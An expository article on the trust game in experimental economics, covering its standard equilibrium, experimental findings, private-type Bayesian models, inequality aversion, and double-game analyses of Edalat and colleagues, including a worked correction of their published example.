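# Private trust types in the trust game: how they change the equilibria, and what experiments show

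## The trust game, its standard solution and private types

The trust game, or investment game, is a two-player experiment that economists use to measure trust between strangers. One player, the sender, may pass some of her money to the other, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever she passes, and the trustee then decides how much, if anything, to give back. If both players care only about their own earnings, and both know it, game theory predicts that neither will give the other anything. Yet in experiments most senders pass something, and many trustees give back more than the sender passed.

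One explanation is that people differ in how trusting or prosocial they are, and each player knows her own disposition but can only guess her partner's. Game theorists call such a trait a private type. A trust game with private types can have quite different equilibria from the standard game, including some in which a purely selfish sender sends money.

### The rules

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) set out the now-standard rules in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. The sender and trustee each start with $10. The sender sends an amount s between 0 and 10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee receives 3s. The trustee then returns an amount r between 0 and 3s. The sender ends with 10 − s + r and the trustee with 10 + 3s − r.

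Suppose the sender passes $5. The trustee receives $15 and now holds $25. If he returns $7, the sender finishes with 10 − 5 + 7 = $12 and the trustee with 10 + 15 − 7 = $18, so both have gained. If he returns nothing, she finishes with $5 and he with $25. Each dollar the sender passes adds two dollars to the pair's total, and the trustee's choice only determines how that total is divided.

Much of the theory uses a smaller game in which each player has just two choices. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2016), in *Incomplete Information, Guilt, and Trust*, call their version the Trust Minigame. The sender chooses Out or In. Out ends the game, and after In the trustee chooses Share or Keep. The payoffs are these:

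| Sender | Trustee | Sender gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | no choice | 1 | 1 |
| In | Share | 2 | 2 |
| In | Keep | 0 | 4 |

A game with two choices a side captures trust only if its payoffs meet certain conditions, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) give in *Trust Games and Beyond*. The sender must do better if the trustee honours her trust than if she never offers it, and worse if he abuses it (here 2 > 1 > 0). The trustee must earn most by abusing trust, but still prefer honouring it to receiving none (4 > 2 > 1). As in the investment game, the trustee's choice in the minigame does not change the joint total. After In, the players hold 4 units between them whether he shares or keeps, so a sender who cared only about the joint total would go In even if she expected nothing back. In an older game by the economist David Kreps, the first to be called a "trust game", abuse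 destroys half of the joint gain. Both players get $0 without trust and $10 each if the trustee honours it, while abuse leaves the sender with −$5 and the trustee with $15.

### Why selfish players send nothing

The standard solution works backwards from the last move. A selfish trustee keeps all of the 3s he receives, whatever s is, because returning any of it would reduce his payoff. The sender foresees this and passes nothing, since passing s would leave her with 10 − s. In the minigame, the trustee prefers Keep (4 against 2), and the sender, who foresees this, prefers Out (1 against 0). Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is best at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches.

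Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard. It requires only that neither player can gain by changing their own plan while the other's stays fixed. In some games this allows very different outcomes, because a player can plan a threat or a promise that he would not want to carry out. In the trust game it allows no new outcomes. If the sender passed a positive amount s in a Nash equilibrium, the trustee would get to move, and returning any money would lower his payoff, so he would return zero. The sender would then end with 10 − s when she could have kept 10, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The same argument covers randomised plans, because the trustee returns nothing after any amount above zero that the sender passes with positive probability, and each such amount therefore leaves her with less than $10.

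There are other Nash equilibria, but the sender passes nothing in any of them, and they differ only in what the trustee plans to do if she does pass money. For example, he might plan to return exactly what she passed. She would gain nothing by sending, so keeping her $10 is still a best response. In equilibrium he cannot plan to return more than she passed, because she would then send money and he would do better to break the plan and keep it. Likewise, in the minigame the trustee may plan to Share with any probability up to one half, and the sender still has no reason to switch from Out.

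The argument depends on an assumption about preferences that is not in the rules. In an open textbook of game theory, Bonanno (2015) distinguishes a game from a game-frame, which consists of the players, their possible choices and the resulting outcomes. A game also specifies how each player ranks those outcomes. The dollar rules of the investment game describe only a game-frame. Bonanno says that a common mistake, sometimes made even by game theorists, is to fill this gap by assuming that players are selfish and greedy.

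### What people do

Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to remove as many selfish reasons to send money as possible. Each pair played only once, so nobody could build a reputation, and players could not sign contracts or threaten punishment. A double-blind procedure kept their decisions anonymous. According to *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics, 30 of the 32 senders still sent something, and the average across all 32 was $5.16. Senders got back $4.66 on average, a loss of fifty cents.

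Few players were close to these averages. Five senders passed the full $10, two passed nothing, six passed $5, and the rest chose amounts spread over almost every whole dollar from $1 to $8. The trustees were even more sharply divided. Of the 28 whose senders passed more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their sender had passed. A sender who could identify the trustees in the second group would have had a selfish reason to send them money, but senders could not identify them, and a theory of the game has to account for that.

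In a second treatment, Berg and colleagues gave new subjects a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done, which they called a social history. The average amount sent rose only slightly, to $5.36, and the increase was not statistically significant. The average amount returned rose to $6.46, so senders made $1.10 on average instead of losing $0.50, though the difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level. Amounts sent and returned also became more closely correlated. The treatment is relevant to what follows because it came close to giving everyone the same information about what sort of people they might be facing.

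The basic result has held up well. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders passed 50% of their money on average, and trustees, in the 137 games with usable data on returns, gave back 37% of what they could. When the multiplier is three, a sender breaks even if she gets back a third of the tripled amount. On these averages, she earns about eleven cents for each dollar she sends, a small return for the risk. Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount sent depends on whether payment is random and whether the partner is simulated, and that the share returned depends on the multiplier.

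Studies vary considerably around these means. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of Johnson and Mislin's analysis with 84 replications, reports study averages for sending from 31% to 76%, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the mean. Differences in experimental procedure explained about 40% of the variance between studies in sending and 30% in returning. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports two later experiments near the bottom of this range, with average investments of 29 and 38 out of 100. The trustees in these experiments had no endowment of their own.

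No newer pooled estimate of one-shot play seems to have replaced the 2011 figures. Later meta-analyses are narrower in scope. *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness* covers 174 effect sizes from the trust game and finds that men send about a fifth of a standard deviation more than women. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* examines how trust changes when people meet the same partner again.

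A meta-analysis of study averages cannot show how much individuals differ, since each study enters as a single number. The best evidence on individual differences comes from *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), in which 7,236 people played the game online. The samples were representative of the adult populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the USA. The average sender passed 60% of her endowment, but the distribution had two peaks, with 40% of people sending exactly half and 28% sending everything. Only 5% sent nothing, the one choice the standard solution allows. Differences between countries accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variance in the amount sent, so nearly all of the variation was between people in the same country.

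Trustees differed too. Kovacs and colleagues asked each person how much they would return for every possible amount received. When the sender passed 5 of her 10 units, the answers clustered around the return that let her break even and the return that gave both players equal earnings. The average return was 37% of what the trustee held, or about 9 units out of 25. This is much more generous than the same percentage in Johnson and Mislin, because Kovacs and colleagues count the trustee's own 10 units in the base. As a share of the tripled transfer, the average return was more than 60%.

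### Types, priors and two kinds of equilibrium

In the data, some trustees keep everything and others split the money evenly, so a model that gives every trustee the same taste for fairness does not fit. If that taste were common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on, one could solve the game backwards, as with selfish trustees. But a sender who meets a stranger from a mixed population does not know which kind of trustee she has met.

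In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players have private information. He grouped everything a player knows privately into the player's type and treated the types as randomly drawn. Each player knows her own type but not the other's, and she knows the probabilities of the draw, which are called the prior. These probabilities let her treat her uncertainty about the other player as ordinary risk and calculate expected payoffs. A type can represent, for example, a concern for fairness, a sensitivity to guilt or a belief about other people.

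In a game with types, a strategy is no longer a single action. It is a plan that assigns an action to every type the player might have turned out to be. Edalat and Hossein Ghorban (2018), in *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games*, give the usual formal definition of equilibrium for such plans. Write t for a player's own type, t′ for the other player's type, p(t′ | t) for the probability of t′ given t, and σ(t′) for the action that the other player's plan assigns to t′. The plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for each player and each type t, the planned action is a choice of a that maximises

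Σ p(t′ | t) · u(a, σ(t′); t, t′),

where u is the player's utility and the sum runs over all the types t′ that the other player might have. In words, every type of every player does as well as she can on average, given the prior and the other player's plan. (Ex post equilibrium is stricter and requires plans that stay best even after all types have come to light.)

Models usually assume that both players share one prior. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) describe this as a strong assumption. It implies that two people can hold different beliefs only if they have different information. Strangers in an experiment may not share a prior about each other's generosity, and the social history treatment is one of the few designs that gave them some basis for one.

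In the minigame, suppose that the sender is selfish and that a fraction q of trustees are of a type that prefers Share, because taking the extra 2 units would trouble them more than 2 units are worth. The remaining trustees are selfish and prefer Keep. The sender knows q but not her partner's type. Going In earns her 2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 2q, while staying Out earns her 1. She therefore goes In when q exceeds one half, stays Out when it is below one half, and is indifferent at exactly one half. A high enough chance of meeting a sharing type leads her to go In, even though she is as selfish as in the standard game.

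Even when q is 0.9, the game has another Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which the sender stays Out and both types of trustee plan to Keep. Out is the sender's best choice against that plan. The sharing type would rather share if he got a turn, but he loses nothing by planning to Keep because his turn never comes. The weaker and stronger equilibrium concepts both implied that no money moves when the players were selfish, but they can give different outcomes when types are private.

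Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out the odd case. It requires each player to choose her best action after every move she could observe, whether or not the players' plans lead to that move. A sharing type would want to share if the sender went In, so he must plan to share. When q is above one half, the sender therefore goes In, and this is the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The concept also requires players to update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. This matters only when the sender could be one of several types. Suppose that out of every ten senders, three are generous and always go In, and two of the other seven also go In. A trustee who sees In should conclude that his sender is generous with probability 3/5, up from 3/10 before she moved. If no type of sender ever goes In, Bayes' rule cannot be applied after In because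 it would require dividing by zero, and definitions vary in how they restrict beliefs in that case. Bonanno places perfect Bayesian equilibrium between weak sequential equilibrium and sequential equilibrium. A weak sequential equilibrium may not even be subgame perfect. Sequential equilibrium is stricter, but it is typically hard to verify and relies on a mathematical condition whose meaning he finds unclear.

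The rule for the selfish sender also applies to other payoffs. EconPort's *Trust Game* describes a two-choice version in which the sender can keep her $5 or pass all of it, and gets $7.50 back if the trustee cooperates and nothing if he does not. Passing earns more on average than keeping only if q exceeds 5/7.5, or two thirds. When the economists James Cox and Cary Deck ran this game, 17 of 30 senders passed the money and only 4 of the 17 trustees cooperated, so passing earned an average of about $1.76, compared with $5 for keeping. Senders may have been too hopeful, but a hopeful prior that they all shared would not explain why they chose differently, because selfish senders with the same q and the same attitude to risk would all have made the same choice. Either the senders held different beliefs about trustees, or they too were of different types.

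## Choosing what the private type measures

To build a trust game with private types, a modeller first has to decide how a type enters a player's utility. Two natural ways to make players prosocial are to have them care about each other's earnings, which makes them send more readily than selfish players do, and to have them care about equality, which makes them send less readily.

The comparison is easiest if the sender expects the trustee to return 2s with probability q, which leaves both players with 10 + s, and otherwise to return nothing. The trust minigame is the case where the sender passes all $10 and payoffs are in units of ten dollars, so the values of q below apply to both games. As before, a selfish sender passes money only if q is above 1/2.

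### Pure altruism

In the simplest model of prosocial preferences, a player maximises her own money plus *a* times the other player's money. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses this form in the prisoner's dilemma and makes each player's *a* private information.

Returning a dollar costs the trustee a dollar and gives him a benefit of a. He therefore returns nothing if a is below 1. If a is above 1, meaning he values a stranger's dollar more than his own, he returns everything he received, 3s.

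The sender's position is different because the experimenter triples what she passes. A dollar sent costs her one and gives the trustee three, which she values at 3a. If a is above 1/3, she gains by sending even if she expects nothing back. If a is below 1/3, she needs some prospect of a return, and the condition is

q > (1 − 3a) / (2 − 2a).

With a = 0.2, for example, she sends if q is above 1/4. (Dividing the utility by 1 + a gives a weight θ = a/(1 + a) on the other's payoff, so the thresholds of 1/3 and 1 for a become 1/4 and 1/2 for θ.)

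So a player with a = 0.5 would pass all $10 as a sender and keep all $30 as a trustee. Linear altruism can explain why people send money but not, for any plausible a, why they return it.

It also makes private information almost irrelevant. If everyone's a is below 1 and everyone knows this, senders expect no returns and q is zero. Each sender then decides based only on her own a, and the trustee's hidden type doesn't affect her choice. The same type matters more in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players there choose at once whether to cooperate, so an altruist has to guess what her partner will do, whereas a trustee has already seen what the sender did. Hashidate shows that when the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to defect, a single correct prior can support one equilibrium with full cooperation and another with none.

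### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes. If a player earns x and the other earns y, the player's utility is

x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

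Suppose both players start with $10. After receiving 3s, the trustee is ahead by 4s. Each dollar he returns costs him a dollar but narrows the gap by $2, and the narrower gap is worth 2β to him. If β is above 1/2, he keeps returning money until the gap closes at r = 2s. He stops there because returning another dollar would put him behind and lower his utility by 1 + 2α. If β is below 1/2, he returns nothing. A sender who passes $5 therefore gets back either $10 or nothing.

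The threshold β = 1/2 is equivalent to the altruist's threshold a = 1. While a player is ahead, his utility is (1 − β)x + βy, so at β = 1/2 he gives both players' money equal weight, as an altruist does at a = 1. But a trustee with a above 1 gives away everything he received, while an inequality-averse trustee with β above 1/2 stops at an equal split, which is much closer to what people do.

The sender's calculation changes more. If the trustee returns 2s, the players are equal and her utility is 10 + s. If he keeps everything, she has 10 − s and is 4s behind, so her utility is 10 − s − 4αs. Sending nothing gives her 10. She gains from sending if qs is greater than (1 − q)(1 + 4α)s, which rearranges to

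q > (1 + 4α) / (2 + 4α).

The table gives this threshold for each of the four values of α that Fehr and Schmidt use, and the share of people they assign to each value.

| Dislike of being behind (α) | Assumed share of people | q the sender needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 3/4 |
| 1 | 30% | 5/6 |
| 4 | 10% | 17/18 |

Inequality aversion makes senders less trusting. Fehr (2009) points out in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust* that an inequality-averse sender who meets an untrustworthy trustee loses money and also dislikes ending up with less than he has. Her own β doesn't affect her decision, since she never ends up with more than the trustee. Because β cannot exceed α, anyone who would share as a trustee has an α above 1/2. Trustworthy players are therefore the hardest to persuade to trust in this model, as they send only if q is above 3/4.

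Fehr and Schmidt's numbers also yield a prediction for the whole population. They assign β = 0.6 to 40% of people and 0.25 or less to the rest, so q is 0.4. That is too low for even a selfish sender to expect a profit from sending, so if everyone knew these shares, nobody would send anything. The 40% figure is a reasonable guess about trustees, since it is close to the share who made sending profitable in Berg and colleagues' first treatment. But the prediction about senders is badly wrong, since nearly all of them sent something. Either the senders were too optimistic, or they had a motive for sending that inequality aversion leaves out.

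These results depend on equal endowments. If the trustee starts with nothing, the sender begins the game ahead, and the return that equalises earnings falls from 2s to 2s − 5. Each dollar she passes then narrows the gap by $4, until both players hold $7.50 at a transfer of $2.50. A sender with β above 1/4 therefore passes $2.50 even if she is certain of getting nothing back.

In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013) ran this version with MBA students, giving senders $50 and trustees nothing. A transfer of $12.50 left both with the same amount. The amount a student sent was related to the return she expected on transfers of $20 or more, but not on smaller ones. Sapienza and colleagues interpret the small transfers as charity, which is a good reason to give both players the same endowment if sending is meant to reveal trust.

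Changing the endowments also tests whether trustees are averse to inequality, and the evidence is mixed. In *No evidence of inequality aversion in the investment game* (Rodriguez-Lara, 2018), the same trustees made decisions under different endowments. An inequality-averse trustee should return more to a poorer sender, but these trustees returned the same proportion of the available funds in every case. The management summary of *Guilt and Fairness* reports the opposite conclusion from a modified minigame with 128 participants. When the experimenters raised the sender's stakes, the share of trustees who cooperated fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, which the study attributes to inequality aversion. Trustees may react to unequal starting positions in some versions of the game and ignore them in others, which would make it hard to treat β as a fixed trait.

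### Four meanings of "trustful"

So far the sender's type has been a concern for money or equality. One might expect a "trustful" type to measure trust itself, but researchers disagree about what trust is. In Fehr's example, A thinks a trustee will repay her with probability 0.3, and B thinks the probability is 0.4, but A sends her money and B keeps hers. Fehr considers A the one who trusts, because she makes herself vulnerable. Sapienza and colleagues define trust as a belief about the other person, so by their definition B is more trusting.

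At least four traits could make one sender choose In when another chooses Out. She may like the act of trusting, care about the trustee's payoff, be optimistic about trustees, or be unusually tolerant of risk or betrayal. The table shows how to model each trait in the minigame, where Out pays the sender 1, Share pays her 2 and Keep pays her 0.

| Trait | How it enters | q she needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
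| Taste for trusting | In adds k, whatever the trustee does | (1 − k)/2 | 0.40 if k = 0.2 |
| Concern for the other's payoff | Adds a times the trustee's payoff | (1 − 3a)/(2 − 2a) | 0.25 if a = 0.2 |
| Optimism | Raises q itself | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Aversion to risk | Utility is a concave function of money | Above 1/2 | 0.71 if utility is the square root of money |
| Aversion to betrayal | Keep subtracts b | (1 + b)/(2 + b) | 0.67 if b = 1 |

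Optimism belongs in the prior, and the other traits in the utility function. If an experimenter tells senders the true share of trustees who return money, optimists and pessimists should move towards the same q, but differences in taste, altruism or tolerance should remain.

A taste for trusting and an aversion to betrayal have opposite effects on the decision to trust, and researchers have reported evidence for both. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found in six countries that people generally demand better odds when another person decides the outcome than when chance does. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) cite studies in which people took more risk in trust games than in gambles. In a model with only one of these parameters, the estimate would reflect the net effect of both.

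Treating optimism as part of the prior conflicts with the usual assumption that players share a prior, which would give all these senders the same q. Hashidate drops that assumption and lets each player hold her own, possibly mistaken, belief about the other's altruism. He also separates the belief from the player's confidence in it. A player who doubts her estimate acts as if the odds were worse, so cooperation can collapse even when the estimate would support it. In the minigame, a sender with q = 0.6 and little confidence might stay Out, and we couldn't tell her from a pessimist by that choice alone.

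Beliefs may also depend on preferences. In the experiment by Sapienza and colleagues, students who returned more as trustees also expected others to return more, although the paper assumes, as economists usually do, that beliefs and preferences are uncorrelated. An inequality-averse sender of the sharing type needs q above 3/4 to send, but her q may well be that high if she supposes that most people resemble her. A model that gives every type the same prior leaves out this link, so a researcher using it might mistake her optimism for a taste for trusting.

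The traits also differ in whose choices they can change. An aversion to risk, to betrayal or to being behind raises the q that a sender needs above 1/2, so it can change the choice only of a sender who thinks sharing is more likely than not. Altruism and a taste for trusting lower the threshold, so they can change the choice of a sender who thinks sharing is less likely than not. In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) found that beliefs were a key driver of trust and that the other components mattered only when beliefs were optimistic enough. We would expect this pattern if the traits that deter trust are the more important ones.

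### How to choose

A parameter is of little use if the data cannot identify it. In *Verified Trust*, Brülhart and Usunier (2008) give the sender a utility function with terms for her own money, altruism and reciprocal kindness, plus a random term that covers confusion and the "warm glow" of giving. They note that the experimenter observes only the amount sent and cannot recover all of these terms from it. They therefore vary the trustee's starting money, reasoning that an altruist should send more to a poor trustee than to a rich one. This test detects only altruists who value an extra dollar for the trustee more when the trustee is poor. A sender who maximises her own money plus a fixed multiple of the trustee's would send the same amount to both, so the test would miss her.

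Betrayal aversion and inequality aversion are even harder to tell apart, because in the minigame a sender who loses b from betrayal makes the same choice at every q as a sender with α = b/4. Separating them requires a different task. Hong and Bohnet (2007), in *Status and distrust*, distinguish the risks of losing money, of ending up with less than the trustee and of being betrayed by him. They compare the trust game with a plain gamble and with a "risky dictator game". In the risky dictator game, chance replaces the trustee's decision but he still receives his payoff, so the sender can end up with less than he does but cannot be betrayed.

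The minigame has a similar limit for trustees. It shows only whether β is above or below 1/2, so a trustee with β = 0.6 looks the same as one with β = 0.9. In *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) model the repeated game with only three values of β (0, 0.4 and 1), because they found that any value from 0.5 upwards produced essentially the same play. They call this parameter "guilt", but it measures dislike of being ahead, not guilt about returning less than the sender expected. They also had to add a separate parameter for senders' risk aversion, because some senders seemed to treat part of their endowment as theirs alone and risked only the rest.

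If trustees can return any amount, a linear model is too coarse. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the same problem in the dictator game, where one player simply divides a sum of money. Their model predicts that people give either half or nothing, but in one experiment they cite about 60% gave something in between. Their remedy is to make the dislike of being ahead grow faster as the gap widens. Suppose that a trustee subtracts c times the square of the gap from his money. Each dollar he returns still costs him one, but it relieves him less as the gap shrinks, and he stops at

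r = 2s − 1/(8c),

or returns nothing if that is negative. When the sender passes $5, a trustee with c = 1/24 returns $7 and one with c = 1/56 returns $3, so different types now return different amounts. Linear utility causes the same trouble for senders, who should pass everything or nothing, although passing exactly half was common in Kovacs and colleagues' data. Risk aversion can account for some of these intermediate choices.

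The modeller must also decide whether the type should describe a person or only her behaviour in one game. To fit a single trust game, the modeller can simply sort trustees into those who share and those who keep, but these labels don't predict how the same people would behave elsewhere. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a more demanding test, estimating each person's α and β in one game and checking whether they predict that person's choices in others. The estimates might pass this test, since Hashidate cites work by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues in which people's distributional preferences were stable across games and over time. An experimenter can run a version of the test within the trust game by having everyone play both roles and asking for their beliefs. People who share as trustees should send only if they believe q is above 3/4.

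## Solving the game when types are weights on social payoffs

A modeller can also give each player two payoffs, one in money and a social one for behaving well, and let the private type be the weight on the social payoff. Edalat, Ghoroghi and Sakellariou (2012) call this a double game in *Multi-games and a double game extension of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because each player in effect plays two games at once and must make the same move in both. The players' social payoffs can differ, which suits the trust game because its two roles are so different. Edalat, Hossein Ghorban and Ghoroghi (2018) later built a double game version of the trust game in *Ex Post Nash Equilibrium in Linear Bayesian Games for Decision Making*.

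A player with prosocial weight θ has the utility

(1 − θ) · (money payoff) + θ · (social payoff).

At θ = 0 she is selfish, and at θ = 1 she ignores money. The pure altruist of the previous section fits this form, with the other player's money as the social payoff. The form is very general. Edalat and colleagues prove that any game in which each player's utility is linear in her own type is equivalent to a set of simpler games played at once. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on what the social payoff rewards.

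### The payoffs

Money payoffs here are gains and losses relative to the starting $10, which both players have.

| | Money payoff | Social payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | r − s | s |
| Trustee | 3s − r | r − 2s |

Edalat and Hossein Ghorban, who used these payoffs in a preprint earlier in 2018, justify the trustee's social payoff on the grounds that it is fair for both players to gain the same amount. When the sender passes s, the pair gains 2s, so the trustee must return 2s for each player to gain s. *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics* (2018) points out that this return also leaves the players with equal amounts if they started with equal endowments. A trustee who returns more than 2s gets a positive social payoff, and one who returns less gets a negative one.

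The sender's social payoff is the amount she sends, whatever the trustee does with it, so it is a taste for trusting, in the terms of the previous section, and not altruism. An altruist would count the 3s that the trustee receives, so she would send money even when expecting nothing back if θ were above 1/4. In the double game, the sender does this only if θ is above 1/2.

### Working backwards

The trustee moves last, so we solve his problem first. His utility is

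(1 − θ)(3s − r) + θ(r − 2s).

Each dollar the trustee returns lowers the money part of his utility by 1 − θ and raises the social part by θ, a net change of 2θ − 1. He therefore returns all 3s if θ is above 1/2, returns nothing if θ is below 1/2, and is indifferent if θ is exactly 1/2.

The fair return of 2s does not affect this choice, because s is fixed by the time the trustee moves, and so is the −2s in his social payoff. He would make the same choice if his social payoff were r − s, or simply r. His choice is also the same as that of a pure altruist, who returns everything when he values the sender's dollar more than his own.

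Now take a sender with weight θ who believes that the trustee will return 3s with probability q and otherwise nothing. Her expected money payoff is 3qs − s, so her expected utility is

(1 − θ)(3q − 1)s + θs.

This is proportional to s. She sends all $10 if the multiplier on s is positive and nothing if it is negative, which means that she sends everything if

q > (1 − 2θ) / (3(1 − θ)).

A selfish sender sends only if q is above 1/3. The earlier threshold was 1/2 because a reciprocating trustee returned 2s there, whereas here he returns 3s. The threshold falls to about 0.30 at θ = 0.1 and 0.11 at θ = 0.4, and reaches zero at θ = 1/2. Above that weight, a sender sends everything even to a trustee she knows to be selfish.

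These plans form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, since the trustee's plan is best after every amount he might receive. His utility doesn't depend on the sender's θ, so whatever he infers about it from s doesn't affect his choice. Some other models make the trustee care about the sender's type, and they are harder to solve. The sender needs to know only the share of trustees with θ above 1/2, not how their weights are otherwise distributed.

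### The published example and its correction

Edalat and colleagues work through a case in which the sender has θ = 1/4 and the trustee has either θ = 0 or θ = 2/3. The trustee with θ = 0 keeps everything. The one with θ = 2/3 has utility r/3 − s/3 and returns 3s. The sender's utility is 3r/4 − s/2, so each dollar she sends is worth −1/2 to her if the trustee is selfish and 9/4 − 1/2 = 7/4 if he is prosocial. On average it is worth

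(7/4)q − (1/2)(1 − q) = (9/4)q − 1/2,

which is positive when q is above 2/9. The general formula gives the same threshold.

The published rule looks different because it has the sender pass everything if a probability p₀ is below 7/9 and nothing if p₀ is above 7/9. This is correct if p₀ is the chance that the trustee is selfish, because that chance is below 7/9 when the chance that he is prosocial is above 2/9. But Edalat and Hossein Ghorban's preprint defines p₀ as the chance that he is prosocial, and the journal article uses the symbol without defining it.

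The preprint's definition of p₀ cannot be right, as two extreme cases show. If the trustee were certain to be prosocial, p₀ would be 1 and the rule would have the sender keep her money, though every dollar she sent would be worth 7/4 to her. If he were certain to be selfish, p₀ would be 0 and she would send everything, at a loss of 1/2 per dollar. The mistake is easy to miss because the sender passes everything under both the right and wrong readings when q is between 2/9 and 7/9.

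In this example, the sender sends all or nothing unless her belief q is exactly 2/9, in which case she is indifferent between all amounts. Edalat and colleagues write that she can send any amount, depending on her belief about the trustee, but the example supports this only when q is 2/9.

The table sets the solved example beside the standard game.

| Case | Sent | Returned | Sender ends with | Trustee ends with |
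|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Double game, q below 2/9 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Double game, q above 2/9, selfish trustee | $10 | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Double game, q above 2/9, prosocial trustee | $10 | $30 | $30 | $10 |

Private types change the outcome, but they don't produce the fair split that motivated the trustee's social payoff. A prosocial trustee ends up with exactly what he started with, and the sender takes the whole gain.

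### A population of senders

Senders in experiments behave differently from one another, and the model allows for this if they have different weights. Solving the sender's condition for θ instead of q shows that, when q is below 1/3, those who send are the ones with

θ > (1 − 3q) / (2 − 3q).

At q = 1/4 the cutoff is (1/4)/(5/4) = 1/5, so a sender with θ = 0.3 passes all $10 and one with θ = 0.1 keeps it, even though they hold the same belief about trustees. Everyone sends if q rises above 1/3, and only those with θ above 1/2 send if q falls to zero.

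If senders and trustees come from the same population, the distribution of θ also determines q. Suppose that a quarter of people have θ above 1/2, so that q is 1/4, and that another 35% have θ between 1/5 and 1/2. Then 60% of senders pass everything and the rest pass nothing. Senders pass 60% of their endowment on average, which is also the average that Kovacs and colleagues observed in six countries. But only 28% of their senders passed everything and 5% passed nothing, so two thirds chose amounts that this model allows only when a sender is indifferent. The matching average is weak evidence for the model, because one can choose the distribution of θ to produce it.

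### Equilibria that do not depend on the prior

So far we have assumed that the sender knows q. In most experiments, experimenters don't tell her q, and two senders may have quite different beliefs about it. An ex post equilibrium would avoid this problem. In such an equilibrium, each player's planned action is a best reply to the other's for every combination of types. Edalat and colleagues cite the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris for the appeal of this idea, which is that no player would want to change her action even after learning everyone's type.

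Edalat and colleagues also prove that plans form an ex post equilibrium exactly when they form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under every prior. If a plan is best against each type of opponent separately, it is best on average, whatever the probabilities. Conversely, if a plan is best under every prior, it is best under the priors that put probability 1 on a single type of opponent, so it is best against each type.

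The trust game has no such equilibrium if the sender's θ is below 1/2 and both kinds of trustee are possible. Each dollar she sends changes her utility by 2θ − 1 if the trustee is selfish and by 2 − θ if the trustee is prosocial. The first is negative and the second is positive, so she should send nothing to a selfish trustee and everything to a prosocial one. She cannot see which kind she faces, and no amount is best against both. If her θ is above 1/2, sending everything is best against either kind.

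This conclusion holds only if we require the trustee's plan to be best after every amount he might receive. The article's formal definition of ex post equilibrium doesn't require that, so it also allows the odd equilibrium from the minigame, in which the sender sends nothing and every trustee plans to return nothing. If the sender's θ is below 1/2, these plans remain an equilibrium under every prior, but the prosocial trustee would abandon his plan as soon as he received a dollar.

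The trust game thus fits awkwardly in an article about ex post equilibrium, and the article describes the game's solution only as subgame perfect. Its general results concern games that do have prior-free equilibria, and how to find them without checking every combination of types. In the preprint, Edalat and Hossein Ghorban argued that it was enough to check the extreme types, in which every player's θ is either 0 or 1. The journal version replaces this with a test on the boundary of the type space, where one player may have any type and all the others have extreme ones.

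The prisoner's dilemma shows why the weaker test fails. *Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibria for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types* (Huot and Edalat, 2025) uses a version in which each player earns 16 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 20 and a lone cooperator 3. The social payoff is 15 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. A player with θ = 0 always defects and one with θ = 1 always cooperates, so the extreme types pass. For a player in between, cooperating raises her social payoff by 12 but reduces her money payoff by 3 against a defector or 4 against a cooperator. She therefore prefers to cooperate with a defector if θ is above 1/5, but with a cooperator only if θ is above 1/4. A player with θ = 0.22 prefers to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, so no single action is best against both. The boundary test detects this because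 it pairs her with each extreme opponent in turn. If nobody's θ lies between 1/5 and 1/4, for example because types come in tenths, the game has an ex post equilibrium.

The preprint dealt with intermediate types by having each player cooperate with probability θ. A player with θ = 0.1 would then cooperate a tenth of the time. But with these payoffs, 0.1 is below both cutoffs, so she would do better to defect every time, whatever her opponent did.

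The correction makes no difference to the trust game, which already fails at the extreme types. A sender with θ = 0 wants to send everything to a trustee with θ = 1 and nothing to a trustee with θ = 0.

### Cutoffs in the type

When a game has no ex post equilibrium, players have to form beliefs about one another. Huot and Edalat show that in a game with two actions and linear payoffs of this kind, a best response is a threshold strategy. With a single weight θ, the player takes one action below a cutoff and the other above it, because the difference in expected utility between the two actions is linear in θ and so can change sign only once.

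In their prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the other player cooperates with probability x. Cooperating then costs 3 + x in money on average, and a player should cooperate if

θ > (3 + x) / (15 + x).

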